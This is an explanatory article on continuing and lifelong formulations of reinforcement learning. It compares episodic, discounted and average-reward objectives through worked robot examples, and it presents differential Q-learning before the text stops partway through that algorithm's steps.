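# Continuing and lifelong formulations of reinforcement learning as alternatives to episodes

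## What is a continuing task, and what do episodes and resets leave out?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot that a program controls) learns from the consequences of its actions. Each action produces a numerical reward, and the agent learns to maximize the total. Most research divides this process into episodes, which are bounded attempts at one task, such as a game of chess or a run through a maze. After each episode, the environment returns to a starting state. A second, smaller tradition studies agents that run continuously without these resets. Some researchers in it replace the total reward of an episode with the average reward per step over an endless run. Others reject the idea that learning should end in one best way of behaving, because the world is far larger than the agent that has to learn about it. The difference matters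 most for irreversible mistakes, because resets limit how long such a mistake can affect the agent.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Both traditions mostly rest on the same model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the environment can be in), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities for which state comes next. At each time step, the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still makes a difference. For a robot, that includes its battery charge and any earlier damage that still affects how it moves.

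A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Learning means changing the policy based on experience.

A Markov decision process can represent permanent damage by including a state that the agent can never leave. If a theory of learning leaves out irreversibility, the omission therefore comes from what researchers add to the model.

### Three quantities to maximize

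A reward scores a single step. To compare policies one also needs a rule for combining the rewards of many steps, and three such rules are common. Write $R_t$ for the reward at step $t$. In an episodic task that ends at step $T$, the natural quantity is the plain total:

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$$

An episode need not end at a fixed time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot conversation, whose length depends on what both sides write.

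Without a last step the plain total can grow to infinity. An agent that earns 1 per step and an agent that earns 2 per step would then both have an infinite score. The usual repair is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With discounting, a constant reward of 1 adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is finite. The discount factor also sets a rough horizon, which for $\gamma = 0.95$ is about 20 steps, or two seconds for a machine that acts ten times a second. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting does not give an agent with an endless task a well-defined objective once it has to approximate its policy.

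They favor the third quantity, the average reward, also known as the gain. For a policy $\pi$ it is the long-run reward per step:

$$r(\pi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n\big]}{n}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over all possible random outcomes. The formula gives a reward a million steps away the same weight as a reward now.

### Four ideas with similar names

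The terminology for reinforcement learning without episodes is inconsistent. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers have often used "multi-task", "lifelong" and "continual" learning interchangeably. The 2024 survey uses "continual task" for a task that could last forever, which most authors call a "continuing" task. These terms cover at least four separate ideas, and an argument about one often fails for the others.

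In a continuing task, interaction goes on without end and does not divide into episodes. Naik and colleagues give the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling a data center's temperature. These jobs never start over, but most mistakes in them can be repaired. An overheated room cools down again, and the next delivery refills an empty shelf.

A continuing task is different from continual learning, in which the agent never stops adapting. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term "continual" for problems in which the best agents never stop learning. They contrast these with Go, where an agent that has mastered the game can stop. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, describe an experiment in which the agent has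 to keep learning because the rewards change on a schedule it does not know. The agent acts in one uninterrupted run of a simulated world, Jelly Bean World. But an agent could also have to keep learning in an episodic task, such as a game played in separate rounds while its rules keep changing. Naik, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Continuing Setting*, call a changing world "orthogonal" to the choice between episodic and continuing interaction. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) includes an argument that an agent can keep learning forever even under ergodicity-like assumptions, which mean, roughly, that early actions have no permanent effect.

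In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) consider a learner with only one attempt at its task. Their example is a rescue robot that has to fetch an object from a collapsed building. The robot knows the building from before the disaster, but now has to deal with unfamiliar rubble without help. Unlike a continuing task, this one ends when the robot has the object. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent can leave every state except success, so it can recover from any mistake on its own and loses only time.

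The fourth idea is an environment with irreversible actions, whose effects are often attributed to the other three ideas. An action is irreversible if no later action leads back to where the agent was. Some irreversible actions are harmless, like walking through a one-way door into an equally good room. The harmful ones lead into a trap, which is a state or set of states that the agent can never leave and from which the best achievable average reward is lower than before. A rover at the bottom of a Martian crater with walls too steep to climb is in a trap.

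Traps can occur even in tasks that end and restart. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) describe a small game with two states and a fixed number of steps. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of -1 at every step. The agent plays the game repeatedly, starting afresh each time, and the best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump to B.

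### A robot that can break

A slightly more complex example shows how much depends on the fresh start. A robot can work safely, earning a reward of 1 per step, or fast, earning 2 per step. Each time it collects the reward for a fast step, there is a 1% chance that it then breaks and earns 0 forever.

Suppose a new robot arrives every 100 steps, whatever happened to the old one. Working safely earns 100 per episode. A robot that always works fast is still running at step $k$ with probability $0.99^{k-1}$, so its expected reward at that step is $2 \times 0.99^{k-1}$. Summed over an episode of $T$ steps, this comes to

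$$2\left(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{T-1}\right) = 200\left(1 - 0.99^{T}\right)$$

For $T = 100$ that is about 127. Fast work wins by a wide margin, although it destroys almost two robots in three.

| Steps per episode | Always safe | Always fast | Chance that the fast robot breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 19.1 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 79.0 | 39% |
| 100 | 100 | 126.8 | 63% |
| 159 | 159 | 159.5 | 80% |
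| 200 | 200 | 173.2 | 87% |

Fast work stays ahead for episodes of up to 159 steps. Beyond that length, always working safely is better than always working fast.

Even in a long episode, the agent does best by working safely at first and switching to fast work near the end. A fast step gains 1 extra now but carries a 1% chance of losing everything the remaining steps are worth. It is therefore the better choice whenever those steps are worth less than 100, which is true for the last 69 steps of any episode. With 100 steps, the best plan is to work safely for 31 steps and fast for 69, for an expected total of about 131. With 10,000 steps, it is to work safely for 9,931 and fast for 69. The robot ends up broken in half of all episodes, however long they are.

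Pardo and colleagues found the same pattern in a physics simulation. They trained an agent to control a hopping robot, rewarding it for moving forward and including the number of steps remaining in its input. In 300-step episodes, it learned to hop efficiently and then, near the end, to throw itself forward and fall, which they call a "photo finish". Such a policy has to depend on the time left, so they argue that the remaining time belongs in the state.

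All of this behavior is rational if the agent really does get a new robot every 100 steps without penalty, including breaking the old one just before the replacement arrives. It becomes a problem when the replacements exist only during training, or only in the mathematics, and the agent will actually have only one robot.

A middle case between a robot that is replaced for free and one that can't be replaced is a robot that can be replaced at a cost. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) notes that continuing tasks can include resets at a cost, which lets a designer balance how often the agent resets against what it earns. Suppose each breakdown brings an immediate replacement at a cost of $c$. Working fast forever then earns $2 - 0.01c$ per step on average, which beats working safely as long as a new robot costs less than 100. A breakdown is irreversible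 only if no payment can repair it, so here it is an ordinary expense.

### Where irreversibility can enter or drop out

Continuing and lifelong formulations remove the reset that replaces a broken robot with a working one. It is less clear whether they let theory represent permanent damage or rule it out through some other assumption. The answer depends on the objective, the assumptions about the environment, and how researchers collect data and judge performance.

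The episodic calculation above uses the wrong objective for an agent with a single robot. A total over 100 steps leaves out everything after step 100, so a break at that step doesn't reduce it. If the total has no step limit, a single robot that always works fast earns 200 in expectation, and a safe one passes that after 200 steps. Changing the objective does not require giving up resets. Pardo and colleagues also trained agents in short episodes but, at each cutoff, added an estimate of what the agent could still have earned from the state it had reached. With episodes of only 200 steps, their hopping robot learned to keep going for at least a million. With this estimate added, a broken robot at the cutoff counts as worthless and a working one as valuable, so the late gamble is no longer worthwhile if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

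*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) warns of another difficulty with the objective. An expected value averages over many possible lives, so it may not describe what a single agent experiences in one very long life. The fast robot's 200 is such an average, but about one fast robot in ten breaks within its first ten steps and never earns more than 20.

Assumptions about the environment can rule out irreversible damage even when the objective would count it. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that learning algorithms with strong guarantees tend to assume ergodicity, which essentially means that the agent can always get from any state to any other. But the paper argues that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

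Resets make this assumption true by construction. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, treats the whole sequence of episodes as one endless process, with the end of each episode leading to the start of the next. A policy can reach any of its reachable states within one episode of a fresh start, so it can get from any such state to any other within two episodes, by way of a reset. If episodes also have a finite average length, the process settles into a unique long-run pattern of visits to states, though this may require a trivial change that slightly varies the episodes' lengths. In this looped process, the robot enters and leaves the "broken" state like any other, and always working fast earns 1.27 per step.

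Huang then applies the point to theorists of continuing tasks, who usually just assume the long-run pattern that episodes guarantee. That pattern exists only if some states keep recurring, and those states work like hidden episode boundaries. Huang concludes that a truly continuing task cannot be ergodic. That seems to me too strong as a claim about terminology, because a robot that has to drive back to its dock uses time and battery on the way, while a reset comes from outside and uses neither. It is still a good warning, because in both cases the theory leaves out lasting losses.

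Resets can also enter through the way researchers collect data and judge performance. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines a reset as an intervention that restores the system to a particular state by means beyond the system's own capability, and notes that it in effect forgives the agent's mistakes. According to Meinert and colleagues, a reset may replenish resources, undo changes to the environment or rescue the agent from a bad position, and each of these cuts the link between an earlier action and its later consequences. *Position* (2026) uses the term "train-then-fix" for the common arrangement in which the agent learns first and then acts with a frozen policy. An agent trained this way may have broken hundreds of robots while learning not to break them. Its final policy can be perfectly safe for the one robot it then controls, but its record doesn't show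 how an agent should learn when it has only one robot and can't replace it.

*On Reward Structures* proposes allowing resets but counting them. It would judge a learning algorithm by the number of resets it uses as well as the reward it misses, and compare it with a policy that gets no resets. This count misses any resets that nobody records. When researchers run a supposedly one-life agent many times and keep the settings that did best over complete lifetimes, they give it extra chances that the count leaves out. Meinert and colleagues point out that such tuning can leak information that an agent with truly one life would never have.

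## Why do critics say discounting gives a one-life agent no well-defined objective?

Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite, but it gives each policy a separate total for each state the agent might be in. One policy can have a higher total than another from some states and a lower total from others. Naik and colleagues base their case against discounting on this. They define an optimization problem as a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate one number. In an episodic task, the candidates are policies and the number is the expected total reward of an episode. They argue that the usual definition of discounted optimality provides no such number for a continuing task, which becomes a problem when an agent is too small to represent every possible policy.

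### Policies without a ranking

Write $v_\pi^\gamma(s)$ for the discounted total that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$. The usual definition calls a policy $\pi^*$ optimal if

$$v_{\pi^*}^\gamma(s) \ge v_\pi^\gamma(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi$$

This definition compares policies state by state. If one policy is better in some states and a second is better in others, the definition doesn't rank them. A ranking that can leave pairs unranked is a partial order.

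The gaps are harmless if the agent stores its policy as a table with a separate entry for each state. It can then choose the best action in each state independently, and Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy has the highest value in all states at once. But most interesting problems have far too many states for a table, so agents use function approximation, a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. Changing the formula's output in one state then also changes its output in others.

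A small example shows what goes wrong. A robot alternates between two rooms, X and Y, which look identical to it. In each room it pulls a left or a right lever, and then it moves to the other room. The left lever pays 3 in room X and nothing in room Y. The right lever pays 2 in room Y and nothing in room X. A robot that could tell the rooms apart would pull left in X and right in Y. This one has to follow the same rule in both. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the values are:

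| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Mean of the two | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in X, right in Y (needs a table) | 5.33 | 4.67 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Always left | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 | 1 |

Always pulling left is better from X, and always pulling right is better from Y. Choosing at random doesn't help, because every increase in the probability of pulling left raises the value from X and lowers the value from Y. Among the policies that this robot can represent, there is no best one. (If $\gamma$ is above 2/3, always pulling left wins from both rooms, so the problem depends on the discount factor as well as on the representation.)

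### Weighting the states

The natural fix is to give each state a weight $\mu(s)$ and maximize the weighted sum $\sum_s \mu(s)\,v_\pi^\gamma(s)$. Each policy then has a single score, so any two policies can be compared, but the choice of weights is disputed.

One option is to weight each state by the probability that the agent starts there. Naik and colleagues reject this because it gives too much importance to the early part of an endless life. The start states may never recur, and the agent may spend most of its time in very different states. The two-room example partly supports their objection. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the best policy under this weighting for a robot that starts in Y is to always pull right. The robot collects 2 on its first step instead of nothing, but then earns 1 per step instead of 1.5 for the rest of its life.

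Another option is to weight each state by $d_\pi(s)$, the fraction of time that the policy spends there in the long run. To see what this gives, start from the fact that the value of a state is its expected reward $r_\pi(s)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, weight both sides by the long-run distribution and add them up over all states. With $P_\pi(s,s')$ for the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, this gives

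$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,v_\pi^\gamma(s) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Big(\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,P_\pi(s,s')\Big) v_\pi^\gamma(s')$$

The first term on the right is the average reward $r(\pi)$. The bracket in the second term equals $d_\pi(s')$, because taking another step leaves the long-run distribution unchanged. The second term is therefore $\gamma$ times the left side, and rearranging gives

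$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,v_\pi^\gamma(s) = \frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

In the table above, always pulling left has a mean value of 3, which is its average reward of 1.5 divided by $1-\gamma = 0.5$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change how the policies rank. Maximizing discounted value, weighted by how often the policy visits each state in the long run, is therefore the same as maximizing average reward, whatever the discount factor.

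This is because an agent observed at a random moment in its long run can expect $r(\pi)$ at that step and at every later one. Any set of weights over time with a finite sum therefore gives the same ranking of policies. The result doesn't apply to hyperbolic discounting, because its weights, which shrink like $1/(1+kt)$ after $t$ steps, have an infinite sum. This repair does produce a well-defined objective, but discounting doesn't affect how it ranks policies.

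A designer could also pick some other set of weights. Naik and colleagues accept that this may be useful in some applications. They consider it an extension of the usual problem, because somebody has to tell the agent which states matter, and the rewards don't contain that information.

### Where the greedy choice flips

Ordinary discounted algorithms don't maximize average reward, though the identity might suggest they do. An agent using Q-learning, for example, estimates the discounted value of each action in its current state and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

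Naik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-state "two-choice" environment. From state 0, the agent can enter a left or a right loop, and both return it to state 0 after five steps. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on the first step, and the right loop gives a reward of 2 on the fifth. In the long run, going left averages 0.2 per step and going right averages 0.4. But the discounted value of one trip from state 0 is 1 for the left loop and $2\gamma^4$ for the right. Because the loops are equally long, the one with the higher discounted value per trip also has the higher discounted value when repeated forever. The agent's choice changes at $\gamma \approx 0.841$, where $2\gamma^4 = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the right loop is worth only 0.82 per trip, so the agent goes left every time.

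Long-run weighting favors the right loop even at $\gamma = 0.8$, because it also counts the states just before the reward of 2, where that reward is hardly discounted. But the agent chooses at state 0, where the reward is farthest away.

The robot that can break has a similar threshold. Always working safely is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Always working fast is worth $2/(1-0.99\gamma)$, because a working robot survives each fast step with probability 0.99. Fast work has the higher value when

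$$2(1-\gamma) > 1 - 0.99\gamma, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \gamma < \frac{1}{1.01} \approx 0.990$$

| Discount factor | Always safe | Always fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 33.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100.5 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 133.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 182.0 |

So even a discount factor of 0.99 leads the agent to wear out its only robot. The average reward is 1 for safe work and 0 for fast work. A badly chosen discount factor also has worse consequences here than in the two-choice environment, because correcting $\gamma$ doesn't repair a broken robot. In the two-choice environment, an agent that has gone left a thousand times can go right the next time it reaches state 0, once somebody corrects $\gamma$.

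### Letting γ approach 1

In both examples, the policy with the higher average reward also has the higher discounted return once $\gamma$ is large enough. More generally, David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy, now called Blackwell optimal, also has the highest possible average reward.

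*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the short proof. From any given state, a policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, and so is the difference between two policies' values. Unless this difference is zero everywhere, it is zero for only finitely many values of $\gamma$, so the ranking of the two policies can change only finitely often. Because there are also finitely many states and finitely many policies that pick a definite action in each state, there is some value of $\gamma$ below 1 after which no rankings change. A policy that is optimal beyond that value stays optimal for all larger $\gamma$ below 1.

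Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as a threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. It is about 0.841 for the two-choice environment and about 0.990 for the robot. The proof doesn't assume that states recur or that the agent can repair its mistakes, so it also covers environments with traps. This generality makes the result the strongest technical reply to the 2019 critique. If the agent uses a table and $\gamma$ is above the threshold, discounting finds a policy that is best in the long run from every state.

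Naik and colleagues know this result but object to relying on it in practice, because the threshold depends on how the environment works, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Most algorithms that learn discounted values also become less stable as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The first objection is serious because knowing the number of states is not enough to choose a safe discount factor. If each fast step breaks the robot with probability $q$, the same calculation as before gives a threshold of $1/(1+q)$, which corresponds to a horizon of about $1/q$ steps. With a one-in-a-million chance of breaking, the agent needs a horizon of about a million steps, even though the robot has only two states, working and broken. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, obtain bounds by assuming whole-number rewards of limited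 size and transition probabilities that are fractions with a known common denominator. Even then, they cite constructions in which the horizon has to grow on the order of $2^{n/3}$ with the number of states $n$, which is about a million for 60 states. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) adds that the running time of known discounted algorithms grows with a power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a cautious choice of $\gamma$ can make them very slow.

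The threshold depends on $q$, and without prior knowledge the only direct evidence about $q$ comes from working fast. An agent with only one robot may therefore not find out that its discount factor was too low until the robot breaks.

The evidence for the second objection, instability, is mixed. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002), in *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, analyzed the discounted and average-reward versions of a standard method for estimating values. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted version's estimates approach those of the average-reward version. With proper scaling of one component of the approximation, the two versions also behave similarly early in learning. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy suggest that poor scaling may explain why average-reward methods had done better in some earlier experiments. But estimating a policy's value is only part of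 finding a good policy. When Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning on a small navigation task with a threshold of about 0.83, discount factors above the threshold slowed learning and those below it led to worse policies.

Blackwell's theorem also doesn't remove the problem of limited representations, because the agent may be unable to represent the policy that is best from every state. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for restricted sets of policies. They study language models that write out their reasoning before answering a question and earn a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Each policy's score is its discounted reward averaged over a distribution of starting questions. If the set of policies is finite, some are optimal for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1. These policies have the highest chance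 of a correct answer and, among policies with that chance, reach it in the fewest steps on average. With a lower $\gamma$, a policy that finishes sooner but fails more often can score higher, much as fast work can in the robot example.

Their tasks end after a limited number of steps, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to a critique of continuing tasks. But the argument also works for an endless task with finitely many states. The start-weighted value of a fixed policy is still a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$, so the ranking of any finite set of such policies stays the same for all $\gamma < 1$ close enough to 1. The argument depends on weighting states by a starting distribution, which Naik and colleagues reject.

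### When the discount is part of the goal

These criticisms apply when $\gamma$ is only a device for making sums finite and the real goal is long-run performance. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a discount factor artificial and contrast it with cases where discounting is inherent in the problem. For example, money may lose value over time, or an outside event may end the process with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, whatever the agent does. In the second case, the discounted value equals the expected total reward before the process ends. If the robot's owner has a 2% chance of going out of business at each step, then $\gamma = 0.98$, and fast work earns about 67 in expectation against 50 for safe work, so wearing out the robot is the right decision. The robot's own breakdowns don't belong in $\gamma$, because they depend on what the agent does.

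In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that the goal determines the discount. They begin with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and rank policies by the histories they produce from the beginning of the agent's life. They prove that a reward function and a discount factor can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, and the fifth concerns the effect of inserting the same extra step before two possible futures, one better than the other. The discount factor for that step is the fraction of the original difference in value that remains after the delay. If the whole difference remains, the goal calls for total or average reward, but if less remains, discounting is part of the goal. On this view, Naik and colleagues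 are wrong to treat discounting as a mistake in itself, since some goals require it.

This is a better defense of discounting in general than of a single fixed $\gamma$. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but never climb back up. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that include jumps. No model with three states and a fixed $\gamma$ can reproduce all of these utilities. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the rewards that match the utilities of the best routes give staying on the high path a value of −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

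Pitis therefore allows the discount factor to vary with the state and action. One can always build a model with a fixed $\gamma$ that matches the utility of the best policy, but it may rank the other policies incorrectly. This is a serious limitation for the agents Naik and colleagues consider, which can't represent the best policy and have to choose among the others.

Recent papers disagree over whether the discount belongs to the problem or to the solution method. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, treat it as part of the agent's preferences. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid has to commit to one of six targets with uncertain payoffs at different distances. To maximize its expected payoff, the agent should choose the second-nearest target under ordinary discounting with $\gamma = 0.8$, but the nearest under a hyperbolic discount, even though only its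 attitude to delay has changed. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), by contrast, repeats the claim that discounted reward is not a well-defined objective. It adds that researchers usually train agents on discounted reward and then judge them by total or average reward, which makes the discount a "crutch" for the quantity they care about. This is a fair description of much practice, and in those cases the discount can't be defended as a preference because nobody involved holds that preference.

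### Does the start deserve special weight?

Naik and colleagues make two claims against start-state weights. The first is that the rewards an agent collects near the start make up a negligible share of an endless life. This is true, and it is a good reason not to combine start-state weights with a small $\gamma$. The second is that the start deserves no special treatment because the agent may never return to it. This holds only if the agent can undo its early choices. If it can't, those choices are so important because the agent never returns to the start.

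Suppose the door between the two rooms is locked, so the robot stays forever in the room where it starts. Always pulling left now earns an average of 3 in room X and 0 in room Y, while always pulling right earns 0 in X and 2 in Y. Neither policy is better in both rooms, whether they are compared by average reward or by discounted reward with any discount factor, however close to 1. The partial order that Naik and colleagues find in discounted reward therefore also appears in average reward. Specifying a probability for each starting room makes the policies comparable. If the robot starts in X with probability $p$, always pulling left has the higher expected average reward when $3p > 2(1-p)$, or $p > 0.4$.

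Naik and colleagues exclude this case from their 2019 argument by assuming what they call "mild conditions", under which each policy has a long-run distribution $d_\pi$ that the agent approaches from any starting state. The average reward then doesn't depend on the start, and the weighting of states stops mattering as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The breakable robot doesn't satisfy these conditions. Always working fast has a unique long-run distribution, because the robot ends up broken wherever it starts. The safe policy, which avoids the damage, violates the conditions because its long-run outcome depends on whether the robot starts out working or broken, and the robot stays in that state.

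The identity between discounted and average reward survives if one keeps track of the start. Dewanto and Gallagher write the long-run distribution as $d_\pi(s \mid s_0)$, the fraction of time spent in state $s$ after starting in $s_0$. The discount factor still drops out, but the starting state remains:

$$r(\pi, s_0) = (1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s \mid s_0)\,v_\pi^\gamma(s)$$

An agent that starts in front of two one-way doors spends only one step there, so the long-run state distribution $d_\pi$ gives that state no weight, even though the choice of door determines which states get weight afterwards. To score each policy with a single number, a designer has to average over possible starting states. Pitis does the same for utilities in general, using a lottery over starting states to rank every policy, and notes that preferences between policies can otherwise reverse from one disconnected region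 to another.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) repeat the 2019 critique in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* and call sensitivity to the starting state undesirable in continuing tasks. Their main results assume a communicating environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The best achievable average reward there is the same from every starting state, so the start doesn't matter in the long run. Where early actions are irreversible, an objective that doesn't depend on the starting state leaves out the difference between an agent that avoids a trap and one that begins in it.

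Average reward can also fail to rank policies from a single known start. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that it need not change continuously with the policy. Many learning agents use softmax policies, which give every action a nonzero probability. A robot with any softmax policy occasionally works fast, so it eventually breaks, and its average reward is 0. All softmax policies are therefore equally good by average reward, but start-weighted discounting still distinguishes between them. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a working robot at the start, working fast on one step in a thousand has a value of about 991, compared with 182 for always working fast.

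## How does an agent learn to maximize average reward, and what does that objective count?

A single step doesn't change the average reward over an endless run unless it affects what the agent can earn from then on. An agent that maximizes average reward therefore can't compare most actions by that average alone. It compares them by how much more or less total reward follows each action than the agent would collect at the average rate.

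### Gain and differential value

Suppose that a policy $\pi$ has the same average reward, or gain, $r(\pi)$ from every starting state. The differential value of a state $s$, also known as its bias, is the total reward above or below that average that follows from starting there:

$$h_\pi(s) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} \big(R_t - r(\pi)\big) \;\middle|\; S_0 = s\right]$$

(If a policy moves through its states in a fixed cycle, this sum oscillates forever, and the definition uses the average of the partial sums instead.)

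The robot again earns 1 per step for safe work and 2 per step for fast work, with a 1% chance of breaking at each fast step. This time, after a breakdown it spends the next 10 steps in repair, earning nothing, and then works again. A robot that always works fast averages 100 steps between repairs and earns 200 in them, so its gain is 200/110, or about 1.82.

Each repair step leaves the robot another 1.82 behind the average. If a working robot has a differential value of 0, a robot starting a repair has a value of −18.2. The 0 is a convention, because the choice of action depends on the differences between state values. The formula above gives 0.91 and −17.3, which differ by the same amount.

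If the best achievable gain $g$ is the same from every starting state, it satisfies the average-reward optimality equation together with some set of values $h$:

$$g + h(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') \Big] \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The left side is the value of the current state plus the average reward for one step. The right side is the reward of the best action plus the expected value of the state it leads to. Any policy that takes a maximizing action in every state achieves the gain $g$. For the working robot, safe work gives 1 on the right side. Fast work gives $2 - 0.01 \times 18.2$, or about 1.82, which matches the left side. Fast work is better because its extra reward of 1 outweighs the expected loss of 0.18 from a 1% risk of falling 18.2 behind.

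If a repair takes $L$ steps, the gain of fast work is $200/(100+L)$. The result depends heavily on what follows a breakdown:

| After a breakdown | Gain of always fast | Gain of always safe |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays broken | 0 | 1 |
| Repair takes 1,000 steps | 0.18 | 1 |
| Repair takes 100 steps | 1 | 1 |
| Repair takes 10 steps | 1.82 | 1 |
| Immediate reset at no charge | 2 | 1 |

Fast work earns a higher average reward unless the repair takes 100 steps or more. Adding a shorter repair to the model therefore reverses the ranking, and leaving the reset out of the average makes fast work look even better.

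Average reward gives a sensible answer in every row, but in the first row the optimality equation has no solution. The broken state leads only to itself and earns nothing, so its equation is $g + h = 0 + h$, which forces $g = 0$. The working robot can always earn 1 and stay where it is, so with $g = 0$ its value would have to be at least 1 more than itself. A single $g$ can't describe an environment in which the best gain depends on the state, so such environments need a pair of nested equations that allow a different gain in each state.

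### From R-learning to differential Q-learning

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate these values from experience. Ordinary Q-learning with $\gamma = 1$ doesn't work, because every round through the same states adds more reward to the estimates and they grow without limit. Schwartz (1993), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, introduced a fix called R-learning, which subtracts an estimate $\rho$ of the average reward at each step. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, describe its two updates. After action $a$ in state $s$ brings reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the first is

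$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r - \rho + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated differential value of taking $a$ in $s$, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The second update applies only if $a$ was the action the agent currently considers best, so that exploratory actions don't distort the average:

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho + \beta\big[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \rho\big]$$

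Schwartz reported a great improvement over Q-learning in some simple cases but didn't prove that the estimates converge.

*Learning Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Average Cost* (Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar, 2001) gave the first full convergence analysis of Q-learning for this objective. Its relative value iteration (RVI) Q-learning replaces $\rho$, the separate estimate of the average, with a function of the table itself, such as the current estimate for one fixed reference state and action. When the whole table drifts upward, the amount subtracted also rises and pulls it back. That amount converges to the best achievable gain. The proof assumes that every policy settles into a single recurring set of states and that one particular state recurs under every policy. The repairable robot meets this condition because it always returns to work, but the robot that can break for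 good does not.

The choice of reference turned out to matter in practice. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the reference should be a state and action that the agent visits often. In a maze, those lie on the shortest paths to the goal, so choosing a good reference requires knowing much of the solution already. Their differential Q-learning goes back to a separate estimate $\bar R$ of the average. At each step, the agent does the following:

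1. It picks an action $A$ in the current state $S$, usually the one with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.
2. It observes the reward $R$ and the next state $S'$.
3. It computes the error $\delta = R - \bar R + \max_a Q(S',a) - Q(S,A)$.
4. It updates the value: $Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\delta$.
5. It updates the average: $\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \eta\alpha\delta$, where $\eta$ is a positive constant.
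6. It moves on, with $S'$ as the new current state.

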